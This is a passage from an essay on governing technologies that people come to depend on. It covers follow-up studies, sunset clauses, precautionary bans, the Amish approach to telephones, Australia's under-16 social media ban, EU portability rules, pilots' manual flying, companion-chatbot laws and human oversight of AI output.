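A long follow-up study would test people's unaided skill before they adopted a technology and every year or two afterwards. Researchers should test them both on their first day without the tool and after a few weeks of practice without it, because people may do badly at first but soon recover, as the studies of colonoscopy suggested. Someone who recovers in two weeks can give up the technology much more easily than someone who needs a year.

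Researchers should ask users whether they are glad they adopted the technology. If many are not, that is strong evidence against it, since people usually grow attached to what they use. Approval from most users is weaker evidence in its favor, because the technology may have changed what they want. It would help to ask people before adoption which changes in themselves they would regard as a loss, and to keep their answers for later comparison.

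The study has to include people who have stopped using the technology. Suppose 1,000 people adopt it and 300 later give it up. If 80 percent of those who gave it up and 10 percent of those still using it wish they had never started, then 31 percent of all adopters have that regret, but a survey of current users would put the figure at 10 percent.

Such a study can detect habits that users regret and a slow loss of skill. It will probably miss any change that nobody thought to measure at the start, and it can't show whether a change that users approve of is good. It also takes a long time, and participants drop out. Since waiting ten years for the results would often do more harm than it prevented, it makes sense to run the study while adoption slowly expands.

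### Permission that expires

Evidence that arrives after a technology's release is useful only if somebody acts on it. A sunset clause makes a law or permission expire on a set date unless lawmakers renew it. Normally a technology stays legal if a divided parliament does nothing, but under a sunset clause its permission expires.

The permission's expiry date has to come before giving up the technology becomes worse than keeping it. Suppose the technology in the worked example turns out to be harmful, and the loss from giving it up grows by 30 for every year of use. After three years, giving it up would mean a loss of 90 and keeping it would do another 140 of harm, so lawmakers should let the permission expire. After five years, giving it up would mean a loss of 150 and keeping it would do only another 100 of harm, so they should renew the permission, although they would regret having granted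 it.

A sunset clause needs a trial or a follow-up study to inform the renewal decision. Without one, lawmakers will hear mainly from the makers and from satisfied users, and renewal may become routine. The US Congress set 16 surveillance provisions of the 2001 Patriot Act to expire at the end of 2005, and in 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. This suggests that an expiry date is a weak safeguard once agencies have built their work around a power, though it doesn't prove that renewal was wrong. Sunset clauses also discourage investment, because a firm may not build a factory if its product could become illegal in three years. That is a loss if the product is good, but it also slows the growth of an industry that would lobby for renewal.

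### Precautionary bans

A government can also ban a technology until there is better evidence that it is safe. In *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, Needleman and Gee use the history of leaded petrol to argue for early precaution. Experts were already warning about the fuel in 1925. A ban that year would have prevented enormous harm and cost fairly little, because refiners could have used alcohol instead.

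The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected to this kind of reasoning in *Laws of Fear* (2005). If a government must avoid any action that might cause serious harm, he argued, it can't approve a new drug, which might have dangerous side effects, but it can't ban the drug either, because patients might die without it. Such a rule gives no guidance because it forbids every option. People think it gives guidance because they notice the risks of the new thing and overlook the harm of going without its benefits. In the worked example, a permanent ban is worth nothing, while a small trial is worth about 72.

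Sunstein's objection is convincing against the strongest versions of precaution, but many versions are milder. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments agreed only that a lack of full scientific certainty should not be a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. Sunstein himself accepted some precaution against catastrophes.

Even a catastrophic risk doesn't always justify a ban. If the harm in the worked example were 200 a year instead of 20, adopting at once would have an expected value of −320, but a trial with 1 percent of the population would still have one of almost 72. A ban is the better choice when nobody can keep the trial small, as with a genetically engineered insect that spreads by itself, or when the harm to participants would be unacceptable. A ban may also be better when a good substitute already exists.

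A ban prevents harm without anyone having to detect it first. Its weakness is that the country learns little about the technology and may never discover that the ban was a mistake. (Other countries may learn something, because they can compare themselves with the one that refused.)

### The Amish and the telephone

The Amish, a Christian group in North America best known for driving horse-drawn buggies, have made such decisions deliberately for more than a century. They don't reject all new technology. Nolt's *You hold the whole world in your hand* describes an Amish inventor who holds patents and runs a workshop full of modern machinery but refuses to own a cell phone.

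In the early 1900s, Amish families in Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, began to install telephones at home. *Sinful Network or Divine Service* (Umble, 2003) recounts that telephone companies promised farmers market prices, weather reports and quick help in an emergency. But several households shared each line and could listen in on one another. Invention & Technology's *Shunning The Telephone* quotes an Amish account of a woman who picked up her receiver and heard others gossiping about her. The quarrel reached the church, whose leaders decided that members would be better off without telephones, and the telephones were disconnected in 1910.

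Families later put up shared telephones at the ends of farm lanes. This kept much of the benefit and removed much of the harm, because they could still call a doctor, but calls no longer interrupted life at home and nobody could chat for long without a neighbour noticing. Over time, business owners moved telephones closer to their workshops.

Nolt explains that the local church district, a congregation of about 16 to 20 households, usually makes the decisions. Its members review their rules twice a year, and every baptised man and woman has an equal vote. Much of the decision-making happens through informal discussion and experiment. A member may use a device for months or years before the district accepts it or asks the member to stop. Newport, in *Approach Technology Like the Amish*, cites the writer Kevin Kelly's observation that a member who likes gadgets often asks the bishops for permission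 to try a new one, and that they usually agree.

The Amish trials of new devices are very close to what Collingridge recommended. The trials are small, mistakes do little damage, and people who give up a device still remember how to live without it. The Amish also agree in advance to judge a device by how it would affect their families and community.

The Amish have applied the same approach to cell phones. Builders began using them in the early 1990s, but many Amish became alarmed when phones gained internet access. In *How the Amish Let Technology in Without Letting It Take Over*, Ems describes one settlement's substitute, the "black-box phone", a landline telephone attached to a box that connects to the cellular network and draws power from a vehicle. A building crew can share it on site, but it can't send texts or go online, and it is too bulky to carry secretly. Nolt found districts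 in Illinois, Indiana and Pennsylvania whose members had given up their cell phones for a similar device.

### What larger societies can't copy

The Amish can learn about a technology by waiting, but only because millions of outsiders adopt it first. By the time a district discusses smartphones, its members can see what smartphones have done to their neighbours. Outsiders also supply some of what the Amish turn down, for example by driving them to places too far to reach by horse. A whole society has nobody else to rely on in this way, although one country or town can learn from another.

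Enforcement would be even harder to copy. According to Umble, people who join the church promise to obey its rules for life, and the church can excommunicate and shun those who break them. Ems calls the effects of shunning potentially devastating. A democratic government should not have that much power over people's telephones. Even for the Amish, agreement has meant serious losses. The Lancaster church lost a fifth of its members in the division of 1910, in which telephones were a major issue, though the group that left put more of the blame on a dispute about shunning.

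The Amish also agree about what they want to protect, whereas a large society includes people who would gladly give up a quiet home for a faster business. A congregation of 20 households can see who has a telephone line, but it has much more trouble noticing a cell phone in someone's pocket. Ems repeatedly met people who owned cell phones although their churches forbade it.

The method may suit smaller institutions in a large society better than it suits a government. For example, a school could have its teachers and parents write down which results would make them stop using an AI tutor, then let two classes try it for a term.

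## Governing a technology that people already depend on

A school has fewer choices once its students rely on an AI tutor, and so does a government once most people use a technology. Both can still act, but dependence has several causes, and each requires a different response.

| Why people stay | What might help | Where it has been tried |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving alone is worse than staying | Leaving together | Australia's age limit for social media |
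| Switching is expensive | Portability and interoperability | The EU's Digital Markets Act |
| They have lost the skill | Practice without the tool | Manual flying by airline pilots |
| They are attached to the product | Limits on design, planned withdrawal | Chatbot laws, retirement of AI models |
| They no longer check its work | Independent human checks | Article 14 of the EU AI Act (not yet in force) |

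A policy may achieve nothing if it addresses the wrong cause of dependence. A right to download old videos is little use to a student who stays on TikTok because their friends are there. A programmer who has forgotten how to debug gains little from being able to switch easily to another AI model.

### Leaving together

The average TikTok user in the student experiment wanted to leave if everyone else did too, but not alone. In their 2026 policy brief, Bursztyn and colleagues discuss four responses: limits on design, taxes, broad restrictions and antitrust.

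They think their results most directly support limits on how apps are designed. TikTok hides comments from people without accounts, and X hides full threads from them, which makes it more unpleasant to stay off the apps. Regulators could restrict such features or require apps to send fewer notifications by default.

The experiment's figures imply that design limits would have to be very effective to get the average user to quit. Compared with a campus without TikTok, using it made the average user $24 worse off, and being the only one without it made them $79 worse off. That $79 loss would have to fall by about 70 percent before the average user would rather quit alone. For Instagram, the equivalent loss would have to fall by almost 90 percent. A smaller reduction would still help people who stay out, and some users who were already close to leaving might quit.

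A tax on using a platform would drive some people away, which would make leaving less unpleasant for others. It would also hurt people who like the platform, because they would pay more and have fewer friends on it. Bursztyn and colleagues think a small tax could still make students like theirs better off overall, but they foresee practical problems, such as a platform paying its users enough to cancel out the tax.

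Governments find broad restrictions easier to justify for children than for adults, many of whom value social media for information and entertainment. By early 2026, 34 American states had restricted or banned phones in schools. Schools are a promising place to help students who stay on social media because their peers do, since much of the peer group is in one building and teachers can see who is using a phone.

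Antitrust is the least suitable tool for this problem. Breaking up a large platform might leave students with two platforms to miss out on instead of one. According to the brief, policymakers would first need to know how much a platform's size helps its users and how much it harms everyone else.

Bursztyn and colleagues also suggest voluntary agreements, in which a group of friends or a whole college cuts down together. Some of these researchers founded Nomo, a company that organises shared breaks from social media, so they have a commercial interest in this idea.

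### Australia's minimum age

Australia has come closest to making a whole age group leave social media together. Since 10 December 2025, ten platforms, including TikTok, Instagram, Snapchat and YouTube, have had to take reasonable steps to stop people under 16 from holding accounts. Companies that fail to do so risk large fines, but children and parents face no penalty. The law exempts messaging services such as WhatsApp, so teenagers can still contact their friends.

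By mid-December the platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts, according to Digital Watch's *Australia reviews compliance with under-16 social media age ban*. Australia has only about two million children aged 10 to 15, so many of these accounts were probably duplicates or hardly used.

Most children who used social media kept using it. *Early days, early insights* (2026), an evaluation by eSafety, the regulator that enforces the law, followed 803 children aged 10 to 15. The share with an account on at least one of the platforms fell from 52 to 42 percent in three months. The share who had used any of the platforms in the past four weeks fell only from 86 to 82 percent, partly because children can watch some of them without logging in.

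*Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act* (Barnes, Hall and colleagues, 2026) tried to isolate the law's effect by comparing teenagers just below 16 with those just above it. The sample was far too small for this, and the result for daily use was consistent with a difference of more than 80 percentage points in either direction. Even a large study of this kind could miss much of the effect, because if 15-year-olds left and their 16-year-old friends followed, use would fall on both sides of the cut-off. The simpler figures are more informative, and show that daily use fell from 78 to 69 percent among those aged 14 and 15 and rose from 80 to 89 percent among those aged 16 and over.

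Few children needed a clever workaround to keep an account. In eSafety's survey, half of those who still had an account said the platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age, and 18 percent said it had guessed their age wrongly. Claiming to be 16 or older was also common. eSafety's *Social Media Minimum Age* (2026), a compliance update from March, describes platforms that let children repeat the same age check until they passed.

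*Why Bans Fail* (Bursztyn, Duckworth and colleagues, 2026) argues that weak enforcement is only part of the problem. In its survey of 507 Australian teenagers in March and April, 64 percent of those aged 14 and 15 had used a banned platform in the past week, compared with 87 percent of those aged 16 to 18. If the younger group would otherwise have used the platforms at the same rate as the older one, about 27 percent of its potential users were obeying the ban.

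In a second survey, teenagers covered by the ban said on average that 68 percent of their peers would have to comply before they would. A compliance rate of 27 percent can last only if at least 27 percent of teenagers are willing to comply when so few others do. But 42 percent of those who were complying said they would stop if a third of their peers complied, which would lower the rate to about 15 percent. Teenagers were also more likely to say that compliers were less popular (44 percent) than more popular (5 percent).

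Teenagers' statements about what they would do are weak evidence of what they will do. A later version of the paper, *Understanding the Limits of Social Media Bans*, is more cautious and says only that compliance "may be difficult to sustain". The regulator's survey also found a small change in the other direction. The share of children who said that most people their age used social media fell from 85 to 74 percent, and fewer parents felt pressure to allow what other parents allowed.

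Xinhua's *Australian teens report little change in social media use after under-16 ban* (2026) describes a July survey in which 105 of 136 teenagers aged 14 and 15 had kept or created an account since the ban. The April estimate counted use rather than accounts, so comparing the two figures doesn't show whether compliance has fallen.

No age group has left together, so none of these studies shows what would happen if one did. The government announced plans in June to enforce the law more strictly by doubling the maximum fine and letting the regulator demand evidence from platforms (Telecompaper, *Australia proposes stronger enforcement and higher penalties for U-16 social media law*). By October the regulator was preparing a case against Meta, TikTok, Snap and YouTube (Stanciuc, 2026, *Social media ban*). The law may also work better on children who are now ten and have never had an account,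 since they have less to give up.

Bursztyn, Duckworth and colleagues suggest applying the ban by school year instead of by age. A typical 15-year-old in their survey had nearly four classmates in ten who were already 16 and could use the platforms openly. They also suggest paying teenagers to stay off, campaigns to change what is cool, and limits on time instead of a complete ban. (Bursztyn runs Nomo, and Duckworth advises it and owns shares in it.)

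### Making it cheaper to switch

The EU's Digital Markets Act aims to make it easier for people to leave the largest technology companies. Since March 2024, these companies have had to provide data portability, which means letting users take their data elsewhere free of charge, including through continuous, real-time access. The Act also requires some interoperability, so that people on different services can communicate. WhatsApp and Messenger have to connect with smaller messaging apps whose developers request it, starting with one-to-one messages and later adding group chats and calls.

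Portability helps people who have decided to leave, whereas interoperability can affect whether they decide to. In the earlier example based on Arthur's model, a person who preferred technology B stayed with A because B had fewer users. If users of A and B could reach each other, that person would no longer have this reason to stay and would switch.

The messaging rule has probably caused little switching so far. WhatsApp announced its first two connections, with the small apps BirdyChat and Haiku, only in November 2025. Signal and Threema, which are better known, had declined to connect because they feared it would weaken their users' privacy.

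The clearest measured effect comes from another part of the Act, which requires phones to show a screen where owners choose a browser. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, reported that the browser's daily users on iPhones roughly doubled in Germany and France after these screens appeared. Mozilla has an interest in this result, and Firefox had a small share of iPhone users to begin with. Browsers are also about the easiest software to replace.

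Older evidence comes from phone numbers. In 2003, American mobile customers gained the right to keep their number when they changed company. The economist Minjung Park estimated in 2011 that this lowered prices by about 1 percent on plans with few minutes and 7 percent on plans with many. Portability can therefore help people who never switch, because companies have to work harder to keep them.

The Act's messaging rule does not cover social networks, so it would not help the students in the TikTok experiment. Portability also does not restore a skill or replace something a person has grown attached to. The GPT-4o user who wrote that another model was "not Rui" might have felt the same even after moving every old conversation to it.

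### Practice without the tool

Airlines have dealt with lost skill for longer than most industries. In January 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged them to have pilots fly by hand more often, in training and on ordinary flights when the workload was low. That July, an Asiana Airlines jet struck a seawall while landing at San Francisco, and three passengers died. The crew had let the plane become too slow, partly because they misunderstood how its automatic throttle would behave. Investigators recommended that Asiana let its pilots fly by hand more.

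In 2016 the US Department of Transportation's inspector general found that the FAA did not know how often airline pilots flew by hand, so it could hardly have known whether they were following its guidance on flying by hand. Since 2019, American airlines have been required to train pilots in simulators to recover by hand from stalls and other dangerous situations.

There is reasonable evidence that practice affects how well pilots fly by hand. In a 2016 study by Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Juergen Hoermann, 126 airline pilots flew an approach by hand in a simulator. Long-haul pilots, who make far fewer landings, flew less accurately than short-haul pilots, though the two groups may have differed in other ways. No trial shows that the guidance has prevented accidents, which are too rare for most studies to detect a change.

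Practice takes time that people could spend working with the tool. In an earlier example, an expert without AI earned 1, while an AI earned its user 1.1 but failed 5 percent of the time, so a user who had lost the skill averaged about 1.05. If working by hand for a tenth of the time is enough to keep an expert's skill, a user who does so averages about 1.09. Practice would raise average earnings even if it had to take up half of working time. But if the AI earned its user 2, practice would raise them only if it took up less than about 5 percent. Employers will therefore be more tempted to drop practice as the tool improves, although it may still be worthwhile if a failure could be disastrous.

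Pilots need a licence, and airlines have to test them regularly. Most writers and programmers have nothing similar, so their employers or professional bodies would have to organise practice without AI. A hospital, for example, could have each doctor work without it one day a month and record the results. That would keep the doctors in practice and show whether their skills were declining.

It also makes sense to protect people who still work without the tool, for example by paying some translators to translate from scratch. They can teach, and others may copy them, as in Lambiotte's model. Schools can help protect skill by buying AI tutors that, like the one in the Turkish trial, give hints instead of answers.

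### Attachment to a product

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, is one of the first laws on companion chatbots. If a reasonable person might think they were talking to a human, the company must tell them they aren't. It must also follow a published procedure when users express thoughts of suicide. If it knows a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is not a person. People harmed by a violation can sue.

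These rules may prevent some serious harm, but they do little about attachment. Most people who love a chatbot already know it is software. An earlier draft of the bill would have banned rewards at unpredictable intervals, which keep people coming back as slot machines do, but legislators removed the ban before passing the bill. The evidence for optional time limits is better. They reduced use in the phone experiment described earlier, though they help only people who want to cut down.

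Companies can also plan how they withdraw a product. In *Deprecations*, OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model from its API, the service other companies use to build its models into their software. Specialised versions get three months and previews may get only two weeks, and OpenAI can act faster if safety requires it.

ChatGPT users got 15 days' notice of GPT-4o's final retirement in February 2026. Business and education customers could keep it in their own customised chatbots until April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. On that page, OpenAI promises notice of future API retirements but makes no such promise to people who use ChatGPT. Someone who has talked to the same model every night for a year may therefore get two weeks' notice, much less than the months a company gets to rewrite some code.

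Longer notice before withdrawing a model isn't always better, because a model that encourages delusions then has more time to do so. A company could close such a model to new users at once and give existing ones a few months to adjust. But nobody seems to have tested whether people cope better with a gradual withdrawal than with a sudden one.

### People who check the machine

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it, and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends. If a system identifies someone from a distance by their face or another physical feature, two competent people generally have to confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it. The Act also requires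 organisations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, so nobody can yet say how well they work. In 2022 the researcher Ben Green reviewed 41 similar policies, which called for human oversight of government algorithms, and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight required.

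An experiment on breast X-rays shows why awareness may not be enough. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside what they believed were an AI system's suggestions. The least experienced radiologists gave the correct assessment about 80 percent of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 20 percent when it was wrong. Among the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82 percent to 46 percent, so experience reduced the effect of wrong suggestions but did not eliminate it.

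The rule that two people must separately confirm a match is more promising than the duty to make awareness possible. But the two may make the same mistake if both have seen the AI's answer. It would be better if at least one of them judged the match before seeing the AI's answer.

Organisations can also test the people who check AI output. Airport scanners sometimes insert a picture of a weapon into the X-ray of an ordinary bag, then tell the screener whether they spotted it. An employer could do the same with errors in AI-written reports. If it planted 20 errors a month and a reviewer caught 8, it would know that the reviewer was missing more than half of them, even if it had received few complaints. The reviewer would also get regular practice at finding errors. The planted errors would have to resemble the ones the AI makes, and somebody would have to know enough to write them.

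### Paternalism, evasion and people who lose out

Many of these measures restrict what people may use or how, and critics can reasonably ask why a government should know better than the users. That question is easiest to answer when the users want the rule themselves. For example, a rule could let the trapped TikTok users in the student experiment leave together, which none of them can arrange alone.

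This defence is weaker for Australia's law. In the survey by Bursztyn, Duckworth and colleagues, 72 percent of under-16s preferred an app with built-in time controls to a ban. The researchers also cite an American survey in which 73 percent of parents, but only 32 percent of teenagers, preferred a world without social media for the teenager. Supporters of the law therefore have to argue that teenagers are too young to decide. The Australian government has compared the law to minimum drinking ages, according to iTnews' *Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online* (2026).

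That comparison also partly answers the objection that teenagers will evade the ban. Some teenagers drink despite the age limit, but few people see that as a reason to let shops sell them alcohol. Age is easier to check in a shop, though, because the assistant can see the customer. Evasion of a social media ban also makes it harder for others to obey, whereas a teenager who doesn't drink can still talk to friends who do. A badly enforced ban may therefore be hardest on the teenagers who follow it. Those who complied with the ban found it harder to keep up with friends and felt more bored, although they also reported more quality time with friends and family.

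Evasion can also hide what children are doing. The share of parents who didn't know their child had recently used social media rose from 23 to 33 percent in the regulator's survey. LifeLab, a health education programme at the University of Southampton, warns that platforms may remove protections for young users if they assume that all young users have left.

Some people lose a great deal even when a restriction works. Many students valued having TikTok on campus, and a teenager who is isolated at school may have most of their friends online. Reddit is also challenging the Australian law in the High Court on the grounds that it limits political expression, according to EconoTimes' *Australia’s High Court Hears Challenges to Under-16 Social Media Law* (2026).

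A government can reduce these losses by exempting some uses, as Australia did with messaging, or by paying for alternatives such as clubs and sports. It can also choose narrow rules over broad ones. In LifeLab's survey, 81 percent of respondents supported restricting particular features, and 46 percent supported a minimum age for signing up. But a narrow rule may be too weak to free people from a collective trap, as the figures for TikTok and Instagram suggest. Governments therefore sometimes have to choose between harming some people who benefit from a technology and leaving many others in the trap.

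### Where the tools are weakest

Regulators have the weakest tools for dealing with changes in what people want. They can measure whether teenagers have left a platform, whether customers have switched browser or whether a pilot can land by hand. They have no similar way to measure success with attachment, because they would first have to decide which of a person's attachments are bad for them. The chatbot laws avoid this question by concentrating on suicide, children and honesty about what the chatbot is. That is sensible, but it will give little help to most adults with an unwelcome attachment.

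Companies retire AI models often enough to study how losing one affects users. When OpenAI next withdraws a popular model, it could randomly choose which users lose it first, offer them support, and ask both them and the remaining users every month what they miss. If most people stopped missing the model within a few weeks, a short notice period would do little harm. If many still missed it after a year, companies would have a strong reason to be more careful about making the next model so easy to get attached to.
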